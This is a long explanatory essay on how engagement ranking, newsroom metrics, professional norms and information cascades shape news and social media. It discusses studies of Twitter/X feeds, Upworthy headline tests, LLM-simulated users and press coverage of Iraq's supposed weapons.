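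Malkamäki and Gronow (2026), in *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?*, tried to measure audience capture, in which news outlets adapt to increasingly separate audiences. They chose Finland because its main outlets don't line up with political parties, and followed how 10,646 Twitter users shared climate news between 2015 and 2023. Users in different political blocs increasingly shared different outlets, and conservative-leaning users shared more from tabloids. Malkamäki and Gronow say this is consistent with audience capture. But they tracked what users shared, not what outlets published, and the same pattern would appear if the tabloids hadn't changed and conservative readers had moved towards them. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare an outlet's articles before and after its audience changed.

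### Which accounts did Twitter's ranking favour?

Likes depend on how many people see a post, so a ranking formula also affects who gains status. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues examined which accounts benefited from the ranking on Twitter in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. They used data from an earlier study that had recorded the ranked and reverse-chronological feeds of 806 American users at the same moment. Most of these users leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

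Musk gained the most reach. His posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 users and in the ranked feeds of 179. The others who gained a lot were mostly provocateurs and influencers, such as the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec, whose reach rose from 31 users to 63. News organisations lost reach in the ranked feed, where the Associated Press reached 40 fewer users, the New York Times 33 fewer and Reuters 27 fewer.

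Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, in the feeds of both Democrats and Republicans. To find out why, Efstratiou and colleagues compared 2,667 accounts on several characteristics at once. Accounts that posted more tweets stirring up conflict gained visibility. So did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted, which reached about four more users per thousand. Accounts that posted more about politics or more links lost visibility. After the researchers accounted for these characteristics, leaning right made no difference, but leaning left was still associated with a loss of visibility.

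The effect of Musk's attention fits Podolny's work on status, because status tends to pass from prominent people to their associates. But Musk may also have noticed accounts that were already on the rise. Efstratiou and colleagues present their findings as a description of what users saw, not as proof of what the algorithm caused. Their measure of agitation is also rough, since a language model labelled the tweets and the researchers checked its labels against one author's judgement of 200 tweets.

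Paying for a blue checkmark had no detectable effect on visibility, even though the code Twitter published a month later multiplied the scores of paying users. The published code was evidently a poor guide to who gained visibility. An ambitious user who watched which accounts were doing well would have learned to pick fights and get Musk's attention, whether or not anyone at Twitter intended that.

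### A platform of simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether such patterns would appear on a platform with no complex algorithm. They built a social network of 500 users simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini, each with a biography based on a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users read news headlines and one another's posts, and could post, repost and follow other users.

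The users soon split into partisan communities. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg trace these results to a feedback loop between reposting and following. When someone reposts a message, that person's followers discover its author and may follow the author too. If people mostly repost what stirs their partisan feelings, partisan authors gain followers and their next posts reach more people.

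They conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media more than in ranking algorithms. However, their basic platform did have a simple form of engagement ranking, because half of each timeline consisted of heavily reposted messages from people the user didn't follow. A better test is the version in which those strangers' posts appeared in order of time:

| Measure | Popular posts from strangers | Newest posts from strangers |
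|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Average followers per user | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Removing the popularity rule cut the largest following from 29 to 8 times the average. Much of the concentration therefore came from ranking, though a good deal remained without it.

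The link between partisanship and influence became stronger in the chronological version. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that this may be because extreme posts stand out more among ordinary ones. The link was weak on the basic platform, where the correlation between partisanship and number of followers averaged 0.11 across five runs and was close to zero in one of them. On average, partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers.

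In Efstratiou and colleagues' data from real users, as in the simulation, attention was much more concentrated in Twitter's ranked feed than in the chronological one. The data fit the simulation's result on extreme voices less well, because agitating accounts gained from Twitter's ranking. But the two studies measured different things. A user can be strongly partisan without picking fights, and posting about politics was in itself associated with less visibility on Twitter.

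Ranking algorithms are therefore only part of the problem, and we shouldn't expect a chronological feed to remove the advantage of extreme voices. Platforms are still partly responsible, because companies also designed the repost button, the follower count and the rules for what strangers can see. Some of these features may matter less than they seem to. When Larooij and Törnberg hid the counts of followers and reposts, inequality hardly changed, and the simulated users followed and reposted slightly more.

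However, a language model has no reputation to lose, so the simulation may be a poor guide to what people would do if the counts disappeared. It also doesn't test competition for status directly. The simulated users acted on their biographies, the news and recent posts, and a model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may behave more like a stereotype than a real voter would. Larooij and Törnberg warn about such biases and say that such simulations are hard to check against real data. They got similar patterns from two other language models, so the results are less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but all three models could share the same stereotypes. Each run took several hours, so they could try few other settings. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes using simulated users more modestly, to compare several possible changes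 cheaply before testing them on people.

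## Why do separate newsrooms settle on the same stories?

Rival newspapers and websites often lead with the same stories on the same day, usually because the stories are clearly important, as when a bridge collapses. But newsrooms also converge, without any agreement between them, on stories of doubtful importance or truth. They do so because their editors watch similar audience figures, follow the same professional rules and read each other's work. Editors also compete for the respect of other journalists, which makes journalism a status market as well as a business.

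### What a live dashboard does to a newsroom

Before the internet, journalists knew little about their audience and mostly didn't want to know more. In the 1970s, sociologists found that print reporters ignored market research, dismissed most readers' letters as "insane" and trusted their colleagues' opinions instead (Christin and Petre, 2020, *Making Peace with Metrics*). Readers became harder to ignore once advertising revenue collapsed and software could count them by the second.

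Much of that software came from Chartbeat, whose clients included 80 per cent of the most-visited publishers in the United States when Petre studied it for *The Traffic Factories* (2015). She observed its offices for several months and interviewed staff at two of its clients, the New York Times and the blog network Gawker Media. Chartbeat's dashboard shows how many people are currently on each page, how long they stay, how often they return and which sites sent them. The company promoted time spent reading as a measure that rewards serious journalism, but many users mainly watched a dial, like a speedometer, showing the current number of people on the site. The dial stops at the number of visitors a client has paid to count. One client with a limit of 2,000 said that when the dial showed 1,999, her team liked to imagine that the true figure was 2,450 or 5,150.

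Gawker tied these numbers to people's jobs. One large screen ranked the most popular posts across all its sites, and another ranked the writers. The company divided each writer's salary by the number of visitors they attracted, and a writer who cost more than $20 per thousand visitors for long risked losing their job. At that rate, someone earning $5,000 a month would need 250,000 visitors a month.

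Writers responded by repeating what had worked before. One listed her site's reliable successes, including unhinged letters from brides and videos of animals befriending other species. When a short post about the end of a television series did unexpectedly well, the site's editor ordered another for the morning after the final episode and didn't care what it said. Writers also posted as often as they could, because nobody could predict which post would take off. One compared frequent posting to buying lottery tickets and admitted that it left less time for longer, reported articles.

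These habits can make newsrooms more alike even if their staff never look at each other's work. If readers everywhere click on unhinged letters, every newsroom that follows its own figures will find this out separately. At Gawker, the figures turned people's attention away from outside rivals, whose traffic they could only guess at. A writer at Jezebel, the company's women's site, badly wanted to overtake Deadspin, its sports site, but had little interest in how other women's sites were doing. Clicks let managers compare articles that had never been comparable, as the Stanford sociologist Angèle Christin points out in *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (Stanford News).

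Editors often resisted being guided by audience figures. Even at the Sun, a popular tabloid, the website's editor said he had overruled a program that recommended placing Katy Perry above the newly elected Pope, and that he had to do this sort of thing every day. The New York Times kept most reporters from seeing its audience figures. Some of its journalists feared a drift towards stories about Angelina Jolie, but Petre thinks the more important worry was that reporters would misread the figures or use them to challenge their editors. Editors still used the figures when it suited them. When a reporter sulked about having to cover a World Series game for the paper's baseball blog instead of the print edition, his editor asked for data showing that the blog would reach more readers.

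The same software can have quite different effects in different countries. In *Metrics at Work*, Christin describes her fieldwork in New York and Paris. She found that American journalists routinely disregarded traffic and judged quality by the opinion of their peers, while French journalists cared more about traffic because they took it as a sign that their work mattered to the public.

By the late 2010s, journalists had largely accepted metrics, according to Christin and Petre. Some justified popular material as a way to pay for the rest. Jill Abramson, who edited the New York Times from 2011 to 2014, used to joke that the paper ran lighter articles to support its Baghdad bureau. But the stories editors displayed most prominently still differed from those readers clicked on most, which is evidence that editors also used their own judgement. Researchers can't establish from observation and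 interviews how far metrics changed what newsrooms published, and Petre noted in 2015 that very few studies had compared the articles themselves.

### What the Upworthy trials found

Headline tests give better evidence of what raises the figures. Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, became famous for testing several headlines for each story on randomly chosen visitors. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story before picking a few to test. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed an archive of these tests covering about 105,000 headlines, which Upworthy had shown more than 370 million times in total. After the researchers removed tests that didn't compare different headlines, 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines remained.

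Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word added about 32 clicks for every 100,000 times Upworthy showed the headline. The site marketed itself as a source of positive news, so its readers were unlikely to have come for negative stories.

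Sad words raised clicks, joyful and fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect, which isn't quite what critics of outrage would expect. Moral language also lowered clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking is private, whereas sharing shows other people what you stand for. Negative words had their strongest effect in headlines about government and the economy, a subject that otherwise attracted fewer clicks. This gives political editors a particular reason to write negative headlines.

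The method is crude because it counts words from a list. In one headline, the program counted "kind" as a positive word although it appeared in "kind of important". "Pretty" was the second most common positive word, but it can also appear in negative phrases such as "pretty awful". Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other word lists, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the effect.

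J. Nathan Matias, who helped to publish the archive, later learned of a more serious problem: some of the tests might not have been random. Matias (2024) and his colleagues traced this to a probable error in a web cache, which may have shown every visitor the same headline for a while before moving on to the next. The error could have affected 22 per cent of the tests, all between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks. Its results were nearly identical without the affected tests too.

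Every trial compared headlines for the same story, so the results show that gloomier wording gets more clicks, but not that editors who follow the figures choose gloomier subjects. Sharing may lead editors to do that. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people share negative articles more, which the paper says could encourage journalists to produce more negative work. Upworthy's headlines got fewer clicks in its later years, perhaps because readers had tired of the style. If so, a style that every newsroom adopts may stop working for all of them.

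### The rules that newsrooms share

Professional norms, as well as clicks, make newsrooms alike. Most New York Times reporters couldn't see click data in 2013, so if clicks were the only influence, the paper should have looked quite different from its competitors. Each norm exists for a good reason, and nobody adopted any of them to mislead the public.

News has to be new, for example, because readers have no use for a paper that tells them what they already know. But this rule favours events over conditions, so a factory fire gets more coverage than years of bad air that kill more people. It also encourages reporters to move on before anyone has checked whether the first story was right. Daniel Okrent, then the New York Times' public editor, who represented its readers, describes how the rule can decay in the paper's *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2004). Editors used to say "Don't get it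 first, get it right". This became "Get it first and get it right", and Okrent leaves readers to infer the next version.

Objectivity protects readers from a reporter's prejudices, but it also protects the reporter. In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman called it a "strategic ritual", a set of procedures that journalists can follow when they have no time to find out who is right. They quote people instead of asserting things, give both sides of a dispute and add supporting facts, and can then defend themselves against a libel suit or an angry editor. The weakness is that a reporter can print an important person's false claim because the person did say it, but needs proof to write that the claim is false.

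Balance has a similar weakness when the evidence is lopsided. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. In just over half of the articles they sampled, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained all of it, although climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided.

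Reporters rely on officials because officials have information, can speak with authority and are available before the deadline. The sociologist Herbert Gans, who observed two American television networks and two news magazines for *Deciding What's News* (1979), compared the relationship between journalists and their sources to a dance in which the sources usually lead. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that journalists match the range of opinions in their coverage to the range among officials, which he called indexing. He tested the idea on the New York Times' coverage of American policy towards Nicaragua in the 1980s.

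Indexing is defensible in a democracy, since elected politicians have some claim to represent the public. It fails when both parties agree and are wrong. Journalists then see opponents outside government as marginal, however good their arguments, and every newsroom that indexes its coverage to the same politicians will leave out the same people.

Editors also have good reason to check what competitors have published, since they need to know quickly if they have missed a major story. But checking can turn into copying, which Timothy Crouse called pack journalism in *The Boys on the Bus* (1973), his account of the reporters who followed the 1972 presidential campaign. After one debate, other reporters asked Walter Mears of the Associated Press what their lead was. They knew that their editors would see his version first, and that they would have to defend a different lead over the telephone.

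The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a broader version of the argument in *On Television* (1996). He described a "circular circulation of information", in which journalists read other journalists to find out what they ought to cover. He thought that competition makes news organisations more alike, rather than more varied as people usually expect, because they face the same pressures, pursue the same audience and fear missing a story that a rival has.

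Peer prestige gives newsrooms another reason to settle on the same stories. Other journalists can recognise careful work that the public overlooks, so their respect is a useful check on the pursuit of clicks. At the New York Times, a reporter's first front-page story earned an engraved metal plate, and annual reviews counted front-page stories but not positions on the website. Social media have made this kind of recognition faster and easier to see. Journalists told Christin and Petre that it "meant a lot" when prestigious journalists elsewhere retweeted their articles, but that they cared little about page views. But peers also tend to share blind spots, and an editor who ignores the dashboard in favour of colleagues' opinions is still following a crowd, though a smaller one.

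### When following the others makes sense

Newsrooms can copy one another for sensible reasons, not just out of laziness or cowardice. In an information cascade, people ignore their own information because the choices of those before them seem to outweigh it. Each person may be acting sensibly, but the result can be what *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) calls a "complete blockage of learning".

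Suppose editors at several newspapers must decide, one after another, whether a leaked claim is true. At the start, it is equally likely to be true or false. Each editor privately asks a different contact, and each contact is right two times in three. Editors can see what earlier editors decided, but not what those editors' contacts said.

The first editor follows their contact's advice. The second editor makes the same decision if their own contact agrees with the first editor's contact. If the two contacts disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that the second editor follows their own contact. Everyone else can therefore work out from the first two editors' decisions what both contacts said.

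Now suppose both papers treated the claim as true, but the third editor's contact says it is false. Two contacts support the claim and one disputes it, so the odds are still 2 to 1 that it is true, and the third editor goes along with the others. The fourth editor learns nothing from the third's decision, because it would have been the same whatever the contact said. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every editor after that.

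| First two contacts | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | All later editors make the right call |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | All later editors make the wrong call |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The evidence cancels out and the next two editors start again |

When one contact is right and the other is wrong, the outcome is only delayed. Since two right contacts are four times as likely as two wrong ones, the editors eventually settle on the wrong call one time in five.

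An editor who relied on a single contact would be wrong one time in three, so each editor does better by following the others. But the public ends up less well informed. If 101 editors asked their contacts and then voted in secret, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand, whereas the error rate in a cascade stays at one in five however many editors join. A reader who sees a hundred papers carry the same story may think that a hundred newsrooms have checked it, when the evidence for it came from only two contacts.

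The same arithmetic makes cascades fragile, according to lecture notes from Jackson State University (2015). If two later papers published solid evidence against the claim, the count would be even again and the next editor would go back to trusting a contact. Real newsrooms should do better than the model in one way, because an article usually includes some of the evidence behind it, but they may also do worse because their contacts often talk to each other.

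New evidence is less likely to end narrative capture, in which an outlet that leaves the common storyline loses audience or standing. Suppose an editor who is wrong along with everyone else loses 1 point of standing, one who is wrong alone loses 5, and one who is right alone gains 2. Being right with everyone else changes nothing. If *q* is the probability that the common story is false, an editor who follows it loses *q* points on average, while one who departs from it gains 2*q* − 5(1 − *q*). Departing is better only if *q* is more than 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. An editor who is 60 per cent sure that the story is false will therefore still print it, and other editors will take its publication as further support for the story.

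### Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

The best-documented case is the American press's coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of March 2003. Most leading newspapers gave the impression that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. After the invasion, American forces searched for stockpiles and found none. Two of the most influential newspapers later reviewed their own coverage.

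*The Times and Iraq* (The New York Times, 2004) says that many of the newspaper's faulty articles relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam overthrown. The newspaper tended to give articles with alarming claims prominent positions and sometimes buried articles that cast doubt on them. On 8 September 2002, for instance, it led with a report that Iraq was seeking aluminium tubes to make nuclear fuel. The first hints of doubt came 1,700 words into the 3,600-word article.

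At the Washington Post, the media reporter Howard Kurtz interviewed more than a dozen of his colleagues. According to Kurtz (2004), in *The Post on WMDs*, the paper ran more than 140 front-page stories between August 2002 and the start of the war that focused heavily on the administration's case against Iraq. Both papers also published contrary evidence, but usually further back:

| Date | Newspaper | Report | Page |
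|---|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | New York Times | Intelligence agencies disagree about the tubes | A13 |
| September 2002 | Washington Post | Independent experts question the purpose of the tubes | A18 |
| January 2003 | New York Times | The International Atomic Energy Agency challenges the claim about the tubes | A10 |
| January 2003 | Washington Post | Evidence of hidden weapons is "still circumstantial" | A14 |
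| February 2003 | Washington Post | Experts doubt parts of Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations | A28 |
| March 2003 | Washington Post | Intelligence agencies can't say what weapons Iraq has or where | A17 |

The Post did sometimes put sceptical stories on its front page. It ran one in September 2002 about the lack of convincing evidence linking Saddam to al-Qaeda, and another in January 2003 about the tubes. But its editors rejected an article about doubts among senior Pentagon officials, partly because most of the people it quoted by name had retired or worked outside government.

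Almost every norm from the previous pages appears in the journalists' own explanations. On official sources, the diplomatic reporter Karen DeYoung said, "We are inevitably the mouthpiece for whatever administration is in power." On objectivity, the executive editor, Leonard Downie, said that putting doubts about Powell's speech on the front page would have been "making a statement on our own", though the paper had reported Powell's claims there. Okrent blamed the hunger for scoops and front-page bylines, and concluded that the Times' failure was "not individual, but institutional".

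Some of this was an honest mistake that a cascade could explain. Even Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, expected to find weapons until early 2003. But journalists also had reasons not to dissent. Bob Woodward, the Post's most famous reporter, said that journalists risked looking silly if weapons turned up, and that he had been "part of the groupthink". Thomas Ricks, who covered the Pentagon, summed up the editors' attitude as "why do we even worry about all this contrary stuff?" Sceptical articles also brought hate mail that questioned the reporters' patriotism.

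For these reasons, Iraq is a reasonable though incomplete case of narrative capture. The papers printed much of the contrary evidence but kept treating the administration's claims as more important. Post editors also gave more ordinary explanations, such as the sheer number of articles about the coming war and the difficulty of editing Walter Pincus, their most persistent sceptic, whose drafts were hard to follow. Liz Spayd, who ran national news, thought the paper had pushed as hard as anyone and owed its readers no apology.

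The Post's coverage after the invasion gives some support to the idea of capture. According to The Nation's *The Postwar Post*, stories by Pincus and two colleagues on disputes over the intelligence appeared on the paper's front page 21 times in June and July 2003. Neither the reporters nor the subject was new. Downie denied that the paper had changed its practice, and he had a point, because the failure to find weapons had made the story stronger. But it had also made scepticism safer, and it is hard to tell how much each explains the front-page coverage.

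### The campaign and the convergence

The people supplying the story had a plan, unlike the newsrooms. Iraqi exiles around Ahmad Chalabi wanted a war to remove Saddam, and American officials wanted public support for one. In *Now They Tell Us*, Massing quotes an e-mail in which Judith Miller of the New York Times wrote that Chalabi "has provided most of the front page exclusives on WMD to our paper". On the morning the Times published the story about aluminium tubes, Vice-President Dick Cheney cited it on television to support the administration's case, although the claim had come from the government.

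The campaign worked partly because it seemed to produce independent confirmation. The Times' editors wrote that officials who favoured intervention had often "eagerly confirmed" the exiles' accounts. Suppose an exile and an official are each right two times in three. If they have separate evidence and agree, there is an 80 per cent chance that they are right. But if the official is only repeating the exile, the chance is still 67 per cent, however many officials repeat it. Reporters who can't name their sources or find out where a secret report came from may easily count one witness several times.

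Some people inside the government had doubts too. In December 2001 the Times ran a front-page article about a defector who said he had worked on hidden weapons sites. Experts at two American intelligence agencies had discredited him three days earlier, according to a later investigation by the newspaper group Knight Ridder, described in The American Prospect. Apparently none of the people who knew this told the Times, though they could have.

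Neither newspaper's review found that owners or officials had told editors where to put stories. Spayd said the Post hadn't held Pincus's March article for political reasons or because of pressure from the administration. An organisation that investigates itself may overlook things, but the reporters who complained to Kurtz had good reason to mention an order if they had known of one. The planners chose which claims to offer, and editors followed their ordinary habits in putting those claims on the front page and the doubts on page A18. A similar campaign would have been much less effective if editors had treated an official's unsupported claim as no more newsworthy than an expert's objection to it.

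### Filters without a conspiracy

Edward Herman, an economist, and Noam Chomsky, a linguist, argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that the way the American press is organised leads it to favour the interests of government and big business. They called this the propaganda model. The name is misleading, because in their theory most of the people involved believe what they write. They rejected the charge of conspiracy and said their account was closer to a "free market" analysis.

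In Herman and Chomsky's model, news passes through five filters. The first is ownership, since large media companies belong to rich people and corporations who want profits. The second is advertising, which favours outlets that attract prosperous readers and don't upset sponsors. The third is reliance on officials and on experts whom governments and companies pay or approve. The fourth is "flak" (complaints, lawsuits and organised criticism), which powerful groups can best afford to produce. The fifth was anticommunism, which let people dismiss critics of American policy as friends of the enemy. After the Cold War, they suggested that other shared beliefs, such as faith in markets and later the war on terror, could play the same part.

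None of the filters requires an editor to lie. Companies hire and promote people who share the usual assumptions, and those who don't either adapt or leave. Herman and Chomsky tested the idea by comparing pairs of similar events. In 1984, Polish secret policemen murdered the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko. The American media outlets they studied gave him more coverage than a hundred priests, nuns and other religious workers killed in Latin American countries friendly to the United States.

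Critics object that such pairs are never quite alike. Poland put Popiełuszko's killers on trial, which gave reporters a dramatic story with new developments every day, while most of the killers in the Latin American cases went free. Newsrooms normally favor novelty and official sources, so the Polish case would have received more coverage whatever its politics. Defenders can answer that this only describes how the filters work, since a free press should give more attention to a murder that never goes to trial. That is a fair point about what newspapers should do, but the trial still weakens the comparison as evidence that political interests caused the difference in coverage.

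Critics also often complain that the model can't be refuted, because its supporters can say the filters are working if the press supports a war and the elite must be divided if the press criticises it. The complaint is fair when people explain each case after the event. But Herman and Chomsky also predict, much as Bennett does, that criticism will rise when powerful people disagree and fall when they don't. Researchers can test this if they measure the disagreement before they look at the coverage.

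Daniel Hallin, who studied American reporting on the Vietnam War, thought the model gave too little weight to journalists' professional ideals. Herman replied in 1996 that these ideals were flexible and mostly reflected deeper relations of power. Some critics also objected that audiences don't simply believe what they read. Herman answered that the model describes how the media behave, not how they affect the public.

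The propaganda model and the information cascade predict different mistakes. A cascade can settle on any wrong answer, so across many episodes its errors should favour the powerful about as often as they harm them. If the propaganda model's filters shape coverage, the errors should consistently favour governments and owners. Iraq fits both accounts because it is a single episode in which the error favoured the government.

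Knight Ridder is hard to explain with a strong version of the filters. It was a large, profitable company that depended on advertising, yet its Washington reporters questioned the case for war while their more famous rivals mostly repeated it. They relied more on middle-ranking officials who worked with the intelligence than on the senior officials promoting the policy. But the company owned no newspaper in New York or Washington, and the profession's most influential journalists rarely read its work.

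## Does engagement ranking show people what they say they do not want?

Engagement-based ranking shows people more anger and hostility than a reverse-chronological feed does. People say they like the political posts it picks less than those in a chronological feed, although they are mildly pleased with its choices overall. These findings come from studies that recorded or rebuilt people's feeds. Older studies counted shares instead, which can show what earns engagement but not what ranking adds to people's feeds.

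### Posts about the other side

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. A program counted the emotional words in each post and the words that referred to the poster's own political side or the opposing one, using lists of politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" to identify the political references. The researchers then estimated how shares changed with each additional word of each kind, allowing for factors such as the size of the account's following and whether the post had a link or a picture.

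| Each additional word about or expressing | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| The opposing side | +67% |
| The author's own side | No reliable change |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral emotion | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The effect of mentioning opponents was larger for politicians (99 per cent) than for news outlets (41 per cent).

The paper's title refers to out-group animosity, or hostility expressed towards the opposing political or social group, but the program counted mentions of that group whether or not they were hostile. One of the most popular posts from a liberal outlet, for example, just announced Donald Trump's impeachment. Rathje and colleagues inferred the hostility from readers' responses. On Facebook, each word about opponents roughly doubled angry reactions, while each word about the author's own side raised "love" reactions by 57 per cent. This is reasonable evidence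 that many of the posts about opponents were hostile, though readers can also be angry about the event a post reports.

The reward for mentioning opponents also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at posts by partisan accounts in July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden ended his campaign. Hostility was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became a significantly better predictor right after each event.

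Moral language has a smaller effect, and researchers have tested it more often. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) estimated that each word expressing moral emotion raised the sharing of a political message by 20 per cent. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study on 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15 per cent. It also pooled 27 studies by five laboratories and found an average increase of 12 per cent, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 per cent.

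So the effect is real on average, but it is a little over half the size of the first estimate and doesn't hold everywhere. In a study of Chinese social media, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, moral and emotional wording spread widely when people framed an issue in terms of individuals, but the effect weakened or reversed when the topic was how society is governed. Burton, Cruz and Hahn object more generally, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, that correlations and significance tests are poorly suited to such noisy data.

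Even a perfectly reliable correlation would leave the role of ranking open, because the number of shares depends on two things:

shares = people who see the post × proportion of them who share it

If a post about opponents gets 67 per cent more shares than a neutral one, the share counts alone do not show whether ranking contributed. Equally many people may have seen both posts and been 67 per cent more likely to share the first, in which case the ranking added nothing. Or the ranking may have shown the first post to 29 per cent more people, who were 29 per cent more likely to share it, which gives almost the same increase (1.29 × 1.29 is about 1.66). Rathje and colleagues say that the part played by the platforms' algorithms is unclear.

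Users' choice of accounts also makes the effect of ranking hard to isolate, because people who follow combative accounts may simply be more inclined to share. Research on YouTube ran into a similar difficulty. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or through links on other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

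### Ten posts from each feed

Researchers separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom a person follows by comparing the person's ranked feed with what they would have seen without the ranking. They call this comparison an audit, and say a feed amplifies a kind of post if it shows more of it than the comparison feed does.

The most useful audit for this question is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten posts in their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts each participant followed. Efstratiou and colleagues later reused the recordings to see which accounts gained reach.

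Participants then rated all the posts in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author was expressing, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said how far left or right it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

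| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political posts only | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Readers' feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
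| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, one that is 0.47 standard deviations above the average is higher than about 68 per cent of ratings, and one that is 0.24 above is higher than about 59 per cent. The ranking produced a clear rise in anger and a modest rise in hostility towards opponents.

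Engagement ranking also made readers slightly happier (0.12), as well as sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings keep people coming back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed.

Readers' ratings can be biased, since someone who dislikes a post may overestimate its author's anger. The researchers therefore also had the language model GPT-4 rate the posts. It can't process pictures and has biases of its own, but it gave broadly similar results for the posts' emotions, partisanship and hostility.

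The bottom two rows of the table show that people wanted the ranked feed's posts very slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, but wanted its political posts less. People spend more time on Twitter when it ranks their feed, even though they said they liked that feed's selection of political posts less.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every post, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. Twitter's ranked feed both reordered posts from accounts the user followed and added posts from other accounts, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two changes.

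### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from their stated preferences, meaning what they said they wanted when asked. Each post scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts of the roughly twenty available, with ties broken at random.

Posts in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those chosen by Twitter's ranking. But almost all the improvement came from showing fewer posts by political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own party. The share of posts attacking the opposing party stayed about the same, and the feed didn't make readers feel significantly better about their opponents than Twitter's ranking had.

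Part of this problem may be easy to fix. Suppose a participant wants seven of the twenty posts, rejects seven and is indifferent to six. The feed needs three of those six, and the participant doesn't mind which ones appear, so the feed can show the least hostile ones instead of choosing at random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer showed people more posts from their own side.

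A real platform could choose from thousands of posts, rather than the twenty used here. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of those twenty, so civil posts from opponents may have been rare among them. People might accept such posts if a platform offered them.

### Values that X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the feed promotes the things people care about in life, which is a broader question than whether they want more posts like a given one. They used a list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and the protection of nature, that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed and tested in many cultures.

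In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X answered a questionnaire about their values and let a browser extension record their feeds. The sample matched national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A language model trained on people's judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed. They considered only posts from accounts the user followed, which avoids the complication that strangers' posts introduced in the Twitter audit.

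X's ranking promoted posts about obeying rules, tradition, and a safe and stable society. It demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. It also demoted posts about power and achievement, so it didn't consistently favour selfish values.

The researchers then compared these results with each user's own ranking of the 19 values. They used a rank correlation, which is negative when one list tends to reverse the other.

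| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

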